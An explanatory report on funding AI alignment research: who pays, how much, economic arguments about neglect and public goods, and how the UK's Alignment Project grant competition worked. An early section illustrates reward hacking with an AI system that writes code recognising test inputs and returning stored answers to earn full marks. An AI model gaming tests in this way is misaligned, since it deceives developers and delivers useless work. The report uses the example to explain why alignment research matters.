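# How governments and philanthropies can fund neglected AI alignment research at scale

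## Alignment research and who pays for it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and stay correctable as they grow more capable. Frontier companies (those that train the most capable AI models), philanthropies, governments and universities pay for it. Funding has grown fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its figures include more than alignment research, as they combine technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people).

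### The problem and the work

Developers can seldom specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it to improve on something they can measure. Suppose a company wants a system that writes correct software, and gives it a point for every automatic test its code passes. The system can earn full marks by writing correct software, or by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The second kind of code is useless to customers, whose inputs were not in the tests.

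A customer who reads code might catch this one, but harder cases involve systems whose work is too long or too difficult for any person to check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds alignment research, thinks today's methods of training and controlling AI will probably fall short for such systems. It points to small experiments in which models already act against their intended objectives. Its call for proposals, *Our priority research areas*, splits the task into two questions. One is how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, which researchers usually call AI control. The other is how to design systems that do not try. Funders tend to pay for both from the same budget.

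Most of the research falls into four kinds:

- Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Anthropic, a frontier company, gives its interpretability team the mission of finding out how large language models work internally.
- Researchers on oversight look for ways in which people could judge the work of systems more able than themselves, for example with a second AI system that points out flaws in the first one's answer.
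- Theorists try to prove when a training or oversight scheme would work, and under what assumptions.
- Other researchers test alignment interventions, which are specific changes to a model's training, design or use that might make it better aligned. They apply the change to some models, leave others alone and compare how the two groups behave.

These kinds of research need different resources. Theory needs little besides salaries. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Oversight research needs human judges and strong models, which anyone can rent through the companies' commercial services. Interpretability needs deeper access, because researchers have to examine a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Companies keep the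 weights of their best systems private, so outsiders mostly study models whose developers have published them. Testing interventions can take the most computing power, since it may mean training the same model many times.

Access to computing and advanced models therefore affects which research each group can do. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's view that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, while outside teams can explore ideas that fit no company's plans. The fields OpenAI had in mind for outside teams include economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity. OpenAI has an interest in dividing the work this way, but the division does roughly match what the research costs. Funders can also change it. Coefficient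 Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for top staff.

People may be the scarcest input, since even the higher of two estimates for 2025 is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 620 full-time technical staff work in AI safety worldwide, more than the 484 that the same project's earlier model predicted for that year. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* gives 1,250 safety researchers. These counts depend heavily on who is included, and all of them cover safety work beyond alignment.

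### The four payers

Frontier companies mainly pay for their own staff and computing power, but they also give some money away. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international grant competition that the UK institute leads. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the money as funding for independent research on the risks from misaligned AI.

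Philanthropies pay for researchers at nonprofits and universities. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, and TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) traces nearly all of it to the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expected about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and more from dozens of other funders the staff advise.

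Ten smaller funders appear beside it in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer. OpenAI says the foundation's plans for model safety include independent testing, industry standards and foundational research.

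Governments can give grants, employ researchers in their own laboratories or run a programme with a fixed technical goal. Britain's AI Security Institute does the first two. The United States has AI Forge, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the military research agency DARPA developed together. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum of industry, university and government participants that will choose and fund projects led by universities.

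Universities also pay for alignment research. They cover professors' salaries, laboratories and some doctoral places, and a professor who switches to alignment from another subject brings that support along. But much of what universities spend on alignment comes from the other three payers as grants. The totals below exclude the universities' own contribution.

Governments, companies and philanthropies also fund some of the same work. The Alignment Project's backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The announcement by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. This is the same money as the $7.5 million above,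 so adding up company giving and government programmes separately would count it twice.

### Push and pull funding

Push funding, such as a grant that pays three people for two years, supports research whatever it finds. Pull funding, such as a prize for the first team to meet a published test, pays out only if someone delivers a specified result.

Grants and prizes differ mainly in who bears the loss when the work fails. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Under a grant, the funder spends the $1 million whether or not the project succeeds. Under a prize, the funder pays only for success, but the team has to find the $1 million first and will want a prize of at least $10 million to justify the risk. In general, a team that cares only about its average return enters when *pV* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of success, *V* the prize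 and *c* the cost. Teams without savings, or with rivals who might win first, need *pV* to exceed *c* by a wider margin.

Pull funding also needs a result that judges can recognise. In alignment, as with the software tests, a team may meet a contest's criteria without solving the underlying problem. Push funding avoids this problem, but the funder has to guess in advance who will do good work. All the grants and programmes in the following table are push funding.

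### How much money there is

The table gives the most recent totals. "Committed" means that the funder has agreed to a grant, which may run over several years.

| Payer or programme | Amount and year | What it covers | Standing of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M (2024); $351M (2025) | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Grants committed | Coefficient Giving |
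| Coefficient Giving | Over $1B (2026) | The same | Forecast for the full year | Coefficient Giving |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60M (2025); about $350M (2026) | All AI safety | 2025: money it directed; 2026: extrapolation from the first half | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 (2025); about $250M (2026) | All AI safety | 2026: the compiler's estimate | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
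| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M (2025); $100M (2026) | All AI safety | 2025: estimate of giving; 2026: plan | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M (2025); $20M–40M (2026) | All AI safety | 2025: estimate of giving; 2026: plan | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M (2025); about $20M (2026) | AI safety, mostly academic | 2025: grant programme; 2026: estimate | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
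| Alignment Project | Over £27M in total (February 2026) | Alignment research, including AI control | Pledges by backers; first grants to 60 projects | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| AI Forge | $40M, no period given (2026) | Interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness | Announced sum, not grants made | The St. Kitts Nevis Observer |
| Frontier companies' own research | No reliable figure | | | |

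The column of amounts does not add up to a meaningful total, because funders give to each other and advise each other's donors, so some money appears more than once. The amounts also differ in scope. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, against the organisation's own $351 million, because it counts the public grants of two whole funds. The bulletin describes many of its other numbers as best guesses.

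Commitments also differ from annual spending. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, but two of the large grants it describes run for years: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's work on benchmarks and economics informs people who care about alignment, but it is not alignment research.

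The Alignment Project is the only programme in the table devoted entirely to alignment, and it is among the smallest. Its £27 million is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in that August alone. On 20 February 2026, it awarded part of its funding to its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

AI Forge had not got that far. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's forum site, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The $40 million figure comes from a US Department of War release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, that doesn't give the period it covers or how it is divided between the military and the NSF. The programme also differs from the Alignment Project in its scope, which includes adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to make a system fail. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) ties the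 research to national security needs.

Coefficient Giving is still the largest philanthropic funder, but by the bulletin's figures its share of the listed giving will fall from nearly three quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. Far larger sums may follow. In a projection described by TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10 per cent a year would yield about $37 billion. The projection depends on share prices and covers every cause from global health to the arts, and nobody has pledged a specific share of the money to alignment.

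### What frontier companies spend

The largest gap in the table is in the last row, which covers frontier companies. There is no reliable estimate of what they spend on alignment, even though they employ many of the field's researchers and own the models that researchers most want to study.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a figure for safety spending, but its figure measures computing power, not money. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). "Safety" here includes interpretability and evaluation tests as well as alignment. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing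 power than training large frontier models. Safety's share of salaries could therefore be well above 6 per cent. The figure is also self-reported and covers only one week, and it is weak evidence about other companies.

The 6 per cent share cannot be converted into dollars using Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure, because the share applies only to research and development. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put that total at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, relying on Reuters' account of Anthropic's draft prospectus (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public), reports that the company left out its spending on safety research and called the returns on it unclear.

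Reliable counts of safety staff are also hard to get. Parmy Olson asked four companies for staff numbers for a Bloomberg column, published in India by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, and got none. At Olson's request, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 per cent. The count included temporary fellows and people who report software bugs for a reward, but it will have missed staff whose profiles do not mention safety. Three of the companies said the count was too low, but none gave a corrected figure. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number.

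Even with full disclosure, it would be hard to define what counts as alignment spending. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can make it both better aligned and easier to sell, so a company could classify the cost either way. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, which tries to define which uses of computing power improve AI capabilities so that a law or voluntary agreement could limit them. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy to define exactly, and chose to count doubtful cases as capability work, partly because companies would have an incentive to label their activities as something else. An estimate of alignment spending would need a similar rule, and someone outside the companies to apply it. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development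 inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as the division of computing power. That could make the 6 per cent figure more trustworthy, but it would still only be a share of computing power at one company.

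## What "neglected" means and why outside money may be needed

People who call alignment research neglected may mean that the whole field has too little money, that certain branches of it do, or that funders overlook certain ideas because they are unfashionable. Each problem calls for different spending. If the whole field is short of money, a funder can give to almost any competent group. If only one branch, such as theory, is short, a bigger budget for "alignment" may go mostly to branches that already have enough. And a funder who thinks the best ideas are unfashionable can't rely on the field's experts to find them.

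### Neglect at the margin

An area is neglected if it receives less money and effort than its expected value at the margin would justify. Expected value at the margin means what the next dollar would be expected to achieve, given what people already spend.

Suppose spending *S* dollars in an area produces a value of *k*·ln(*S*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *k* reflects how important and tractable the area is. Each doubling of spending then adds the same amount of value, and the next dollar is worth *k*/*S*. Compare an area that gets $5 million with one that gets $500 million. If *k* is equal, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in the smaller area. If the smaller area's *k* is a hundredth of the larger one's, the next dollar does the same good in both. If its *k* is lower still, the smaller area is overfunded relative to the larger one, so having few funders does not by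 itself make an area neglected.

Some of the confusion comes from a framework popular among philanthropists, which multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness. The EA Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, traces it to Holden Karnofsky's work around 2013. In the later quantitative version, "neglectedness" is 1/*S*, and the other two factors supply *k*. Quoting only the small budget therefore leaves out *k*.

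The logarithm is a rough assumption, but there is a reasonable argument for it. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field whose problems range from very easy to very hard, with similar numbers of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty and no link between difficulty and benefit. Solving the problems that cost about $10 million each takes ten times as much money as solving those that cost $1 million each, and yields about the same benefit. So each tenfold increase in spending buys roughly the same amount of good. The argument does not hold near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than all the others. Alignment research is young and could have such a discovery.

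The $5 million area's advantage depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient Giving treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but has used a gentler curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell, on which the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to *S*^0.375. On that curve, the area's advantage at equal *k* shrinks from 100-fold to less than sixfold.

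An area may also be neglected because other funders saw a problem with it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers an extreme case in which all funders share the same values and know the same facts. They move money around until the next dollar does the same amount of good in every area they fund, and leave out only the areas where even the first dollar would do less. The areas with no money are then the worst places to give. Real funders are less consistent, but their absence is still some evidence against an area. The essay recommends looking for areas that lack money for reasons unrelated to their merit, such as other funders having different values. It also questions whether returns always diminish. A theory group might achieve little with two people and a lot with ten, in which case a small grant to an empty area could be wasted.

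### Is the whole field underfunded?

The rapid growth in AI safety funding should lower the value of the next dollar unless the opportunities grow too. The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion or so for 2026, with some double counting. If *k* stayed the same, the logarithmic formula would make an additional dollar in 2026 worth about a third as much as one in 2025. This comparison doesn't show whether either year's total was enough.

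Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate how much would be enough. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the danger from AI much as economists treated deaths from Covid-19. One person, who stands for the whole population, divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. This person chooses *x* to maximise

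*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))·*β*·*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of life after the danger has passed, and *β* discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending more means consuming less today in return for a better chance of having a future. Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending according to

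*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀·e^(−*αx*),

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is how quickly money removes that share (with the population set to 1). He solved the model for a baseline, then ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain values at random from ranges.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the main simulations |
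|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10M | $5M–15M |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

In the baseline, the best spending level was 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Across the simulations, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of simulations and zero in 33 per cent. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of simulations with no spending fell to about 13 per cent.

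The numbers are large because the US government values a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. After adjusting for ageing and discounting over ten years, Jones gets a value of roughly 120 years of income. Multiplying by a 1 per cent risk, half of it removable, gives 0.6 of a year's GDP as the most that people would pay to remove what they can. He then shows that spending nothing is best only when

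(share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years available) × (willingness to pay) < 1.

In the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero.

The result therefore depends heavily on how effective the spending is. Jones has no data on that, so he picked a baseline and a wide range. His model also covers spending on all catastrophic risks from AI, including engineered viruses, so it does not give a budget for alignment research. Still, the gap is very wide. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Even if alignment deserved only a hundredth of that, its share would exceed everything the bulletin expects philanthropies to give to AI safety in 2026. Company spending,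 which nobody has measured reliably, could narrow the gap, as could a shortage of people able to use the money well.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stronger conclusion, but their argument for it is weaker. They find that even if the risk of extinction is about 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it, and they call current underinvestment "colossal". But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment makes survival certain. This shows how much safety is worth, but not whether another billion dollars of research would reduce the risk, a question Jones at least includes in his model.

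### Are some branches short of people?

In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett claimed in the title of a short forum post, *PSA*, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They meant the alignment of superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people. They listed four exceptions: the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a theoretical idea of Paul Christiano's; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and scattered people at universities or working alone. They classed most other safety work, such as AI control and tests of dangerous capabilities, as helping only indirectly.

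One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who study today's models through, for example, interpretability or research on how honesty carries over to new situations. The two sides largely agreed about who was doing what but disagreed about whether methods that improve current models will help with much stronger ones. Nguyen and Barnett later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative", changed it to refer to working "directly" on "superintelligent alignment", and conceded that the boundary of such work was debatable.

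Neither count shows neglect, because both are estimates of *S*. The authors took no position on whether the small number was a mistake and noted that they don't work on alignment themselves. The commenter with the higher count did address the margin, arguing that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community underrate foundational work and methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes. Another commenter attributed the shortage to the difficulty of connecting abstract theory to the language models that companies build. Someone else disputed this, at least for the Alignment Research Center, whose methods are meant for such models.

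Whether a philanthropy should fund theorists depends on why they lack money. It should step in if companies prefer work that helps the next product, but not if people close to the models have good reason to expect little from theory. One participant observed that company staff probably have relevant private information, but also incentives that could bias them. The case that foundational theory is neglected is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of people who disagree.

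### Unfashionable ideas

In *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, the software company AE Studio argues that talent and funding are concentrated on a handful of agendas while most of the possible directions remain unexplored. Its alignment team has about 15 full-time staff, by the estimate in *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*. AE Studio proposes testing many unusual ideas by giving the researchers who have them engineers, management and computing power, and finding out quickly which ideas work. For example, the team is interested in building concern for others into how an AI system makes decisions, drawing on theories of empathy and of how people model other minds.

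A portfolio of unlikely ideas can have a good chance of producing at least one success. If 100 independent ideas each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance, that figure falls to about 1 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the odds of each idea, which funders cannot infer from its unpopularity. It also depends on the ideas being independent, and those that share a mistaken assumption will tend to fail together.

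AE Studio also states that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve alignment before AI matches people's general abilities. This is a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that any particular one is better. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) adds historical examples of discoveries that began on the fringe, including continental drift and artificial neural networks. These ideas all succeeded, so to estimate the odds, a funder would also need to know how many fringe ideas failed.

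Under the definition above, AE Studio has shown that its ideas receive little money, but not yet that the next dollar does more good there than elsewhere. It could also profit if governments accept its argument. It advertises itself to government as "Ready to contract", lists three public procurement marketplaces that have deemed its work eligible for purchase, and runs *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded program of short alignment projects. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but a funder should want evidence from someone who doesn't stand to win the contracts.

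### Why companies might not pay

Even if an area is neglected, governments and philanthropies may not need to fund it, since frontier companies have more money and better access to the models. The case for outside money rests on four premises: that alignment results benefit everyone, that a company paying for them captures only part of the benefit, that grants lead to additional work rather than merely replacing company spending, and that outsiders can do useful work without full access to frontier models.

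Suppose a study costs 10 and its published results are worth 4 to each of five companies. Together they would gain 20, so the study should go ahead. But a company that paid for it alone would spend 10 to gain 4, so none will. If they split the cost, each would pay 2 for a net gain of 2, but a company that lets the others pay gains the full 4. Economists call this behavior free-riding, and a result that anyone can use without using it up is a public good. An outside funder who pays the 10 gets the study done, and people outside the five companies may also benefit.

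Much alignment research has the features that produce this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) infers that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied because its upfront costs are high and its benefits spill over to others. It considers public grants essential, but also suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance through a body they jointly own, which would in effect make them share the cost of safety research. Companies can also share costs voluntarily, as several do by backing the Alignment Project.

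Not every result is a public good in this sense. A company may keep a result secret, or the result may depend so closely on one company's training methods that nobody else can use it. Publishing results can also do harm. If an alignment method makes models more capable, publishing it helps every developer build stronger systems, including those with no interest in alignment. A funder who relies on the public-good argument should therefore ask both who could use a result and what it would make easier.

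### Whether alignment pays for itself

If the study in the free-rider example is worth 12 to one of the companies, that company will pay the cost of 10 itself, and no grant is needed. Customers pay for reliable models, so this probably happens with some alignment work.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a theoretical market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. These could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of these mistakes, so they will pay more for a safer model or train it further themselves. Tsoy found that competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its improvements help all the agencies but it gets only part of the gain when it bargains over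 fees.

The model supports the objection for everyday faults, but the original argument may still hold for frontier companies. The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, where the incentives look worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest when harms are delayed, spread out or hard to trace, and fall on third parties. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety as a familiar result in models of AI races, where companies compete for the prize of arriving first but share the risk of disaster. Jones compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others. He also raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

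AE Studio also argues that the right kind of alignment research improves a model's abilities, so companies will adopt it out of self-interest. Its earlier essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, proposes that aligned systems could cost less or perform better than unaligned ones, whereas the usual view is that alignment carries a "tax" in extra cost or lost performance. The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and all the leading companies adopted it because it made models more useful.

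Rosenblatt lists ten more examples. In one, models trained to criticise wrong solutions to mathematical problems, using only about 50,000 examples, did better than models trained to imitate correct solutions. In another, a small add-on model corrected a larger model's answers, making them more helpful and less harmful. Several of the ten could be classed as ordinary capability research. Better results in mathematics show that a model makes fewer errors, but not that a much stronger model would pursue what people intend.

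Replies to the 2024 essay raised further problems. One commenter pointed out that even if alignment work improves a company's models a little, the company still loses out by funding it when the same money would improve them more elsewhere. Another noted that alignment work could make AI more useful on average and still leave a safe system harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio accepted the second point and said it was looking for techniques strong enough to change that.

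If alignment research pays for itself, it is unclear why governments should fund it. Rosenblatt wants grants, laboratories and research mandates for neglected ideas, and computing credits or preferential contracts for companies that adopt the best methods. Companies would need none of this if the commercial gains were large and certain. Public support makes more sense for early ideas whose payoff is uncertain or would go partly to rivals. It makes least sense for techniques that already raise performance, where companies can also most easily relabel capability work as alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which presents its author's intuitions, may be roughly right that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes.

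### Whether grants add work

Additionality is the work that would not have happened without a grant. A funder who pays $1 million for a study that a company was about to run has added little alignment research. The company still has its own $1 million and may spend it on making models more capable.

Tsoy's model illustrates how replacement works. Each business wants a certain total amount of safety training and buys only what the supplier has not already provided. If it wants 10 units and the supplier provides 4, it buys 6, and the total stays at 10. If the supplier provides 12, the business buys none, and the total rises by only 2. A grant that gives companies research they would otherwise have done could have the same effect. So grants add most where companies would have spent nothing, or where the grant is much larger than what companies would have spent.

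Subsidies to the developers themselves carry a greater risk. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 model of competing developers, cheaper inputs to AI development may raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that rewarding developers who take precautions can, in several scenarios, keep their choices safe while speeding up development. Whether faster development is a benefit depends on how much time society needs to prepare.

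These results are theoretical, and they apply less to a university group, which has no frontier model to speed up. But grants to outsiders can also replace other work. If a new institute hires a researcher from a company's alignment team, it adds only the difference between what that person achieves in the two jobs, plus whatever is achieved by whoever the company hires as a replacement.

OpenAI said its donation to the Alignment Project let the programme fund more of the proposals it had already reviewed, without changing how it chose them. This is reasonably good evidence that the money did not just pay for projects already due to receive grants. The extra projects might still have found money elsewhere, which the programme could check by following up on whether the good proposals it turned down were funded by others.

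### What outsiders can do without full access

OpenAI sees exploratory ideas as a job for outside teams and also treats their work as insurance. If today's main methods stop working as AI advances, the field will need ideas that don't depend on them. A company whose products rely on those methods has less reason to fund alternatives.

The best objection comes from a result that AE Studio uses for another purpose. In 2022 Anthropic reported that its alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights. An outside group that could afford to study only small models would have concluded that alignment training always reduces performance. Anthropic's researchers said that models near the state of the art may have been necessary to reach the right conclusion.

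Outsiders can now study much larger open models, but they still have difficulty when the newest systems behave differently from the ones they can examine. This matters a great deal for experiments meant to predict how the next frontier model will behave, so funders of that work may need to secure access to models as well as pay the researchers. It hardly affects theorists' proofs, although someone still has to check that the assumptions hold for real systems.

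## Open competitions for research grants

An open call is a public competition for grants with a deadline, a stated scope and expert review. It suits funders who think people they have never met, such as economists who have not yet worked on AI, have good alignment ideas. The best-documented example is the Alignment Project, because the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its rules, application form and timetable.

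The UK's AI Security Institute launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies could instead seek venture capital from private backers. The smallest grants were £50,000, and every shortlisted team would get a mentor from the institute's staff.

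### Scope and first application

A funder first decides what the competition covers. A narrow scope saves unsuitable applicants the trouble of applying, but it also excludes ideas the funder hasn't thought of. The Alignment Project asked the two broad questions described earlier, about stopping dangerous actions and about designing systems that don't attempt them, and added a list of priority areas. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates, but acknowledged in the same post that many of its alignment questions concerned oversight methods such as debate, and that it still had to develop other areas in similar detail. Applicants could propose topics outside the list. At this stage they only had to read the call, although a newcomer might need a while to work out whether a problem in economics counts as alignment.

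The first application lets the funder reject weak or irrelevant proposals with little effort. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had six weeks to confirm that their organisation was eligible and fill in a short form. They could use up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed up to five relevant earlier works.

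A short first form saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose the form takes two days to complete and a full proposal takes 15. If 800 teams apply, 101 reach the shortlist and 60 win grants, the teams spend 800 × 2 + 101 × 15 = 3,115 working days in total, or about 52 per grant. If all 800 had to write full proposals, they would spend 12,000 days, or 200 per grant. The drawback is that reviewers reject most applicants after reading only a few pages.

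### Review and shortlist

Staff first checked each applicant's legal status and finances. Researchers at the institute then used the short forms to judge whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable" (likely to produce something others could use), and whether the team could deliver it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants they had to pass all five criteria, though it also described the first review as holistic.

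A rule that proposals must pass all five criteria favours safe projects if reviewers apply it strictly. Suppose a conventional project has a 95 per cent chance of passing each criterion, an unusual one has an 80 per cent chance, and the judgements are independent. The conventional project then has about a 77 per cent chance of passing all five (0.95⁵), compared with about 33 per cent for the unusual one (0.8⁵). The rule doesn't let a very large possible benefit make up for doubtful feasibility.

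UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60. It didn't promise individual feedback to the roughly 700 teams rejected at the first stage. This kept the institute's workload down, but newcomers couldn't tell whether the problem was their idea or how they had explained it. Rejected teams could revise their proposals for a later round.

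Shortlisted teams had three to four weeks to write a full proposal with their mentor, whom the institute called a Research Sponsor. The mentor could question the methods, point out risks and help fit the budget to the work. Teams also had to sharpen their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. This stage may be the most useful part of the competition for an economist or mathematician new to the field, because it supplies knowledge about alignment that they lack. It also takes the most time, and about two-fifths of the shortlisted teams got no grant.

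Mentors could not sit on the final panel because the institute worried they would argue for their own teams. Outside this panel, each of the project's backers could also score proposals by its own criteria. This makes it easier to bring in funders with different aims, but applicants may not know exactly which criteria they have to meet.

The strong response also helped the institute raise money. On 27 November 2025, Geoffrey Irving (2025), then its chief scientist, posted that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13 million to £17 million. By February 2026, new backers, including OpenAI, had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

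Lack of money probably doesn't explain all 41 rejections from the shortlist. Irving's figures imply that the 100 or so promising projects would have cost £28 million to £32 million, or about £300,000 each. The fund was £1 million to £5 million short of that, enough to exclude 3 to 17 average projects. So either the final reviewers rejected many proposals on merit, or budgets grew during the revisions. Budgets may well have grown, since £27 million divided among 60 projects is £450,000 each, but the total may include computing credits as well as cash.

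### Award, payment and reporting

Grant winners sign a legal agreement so that someone is accountable for the money. UK AISI's *How to apply* told winners of the institute's own grants that the terms were not negotiable and that projects should begin within two weeks of signing. One applicant pointed out that nobody can recruit a researcher in two weeks. The institute replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetable and that it would consider later starts.

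The agreement is with the university or nonprofit that hosts the team. If the lead researcher moves to another university during the project, the agreement ends. The host keeps any intellectual property, but gives the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it.

The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. This limits what it loses if a project goes wrong, but the host has to cover each month's spending first. For a one-year grant of £480,000, that would be about £40,000 a month. A large university can afford this, but a new nonprofit might have trouble paying its staff. The rules allow one advance payment in exceptional cases.

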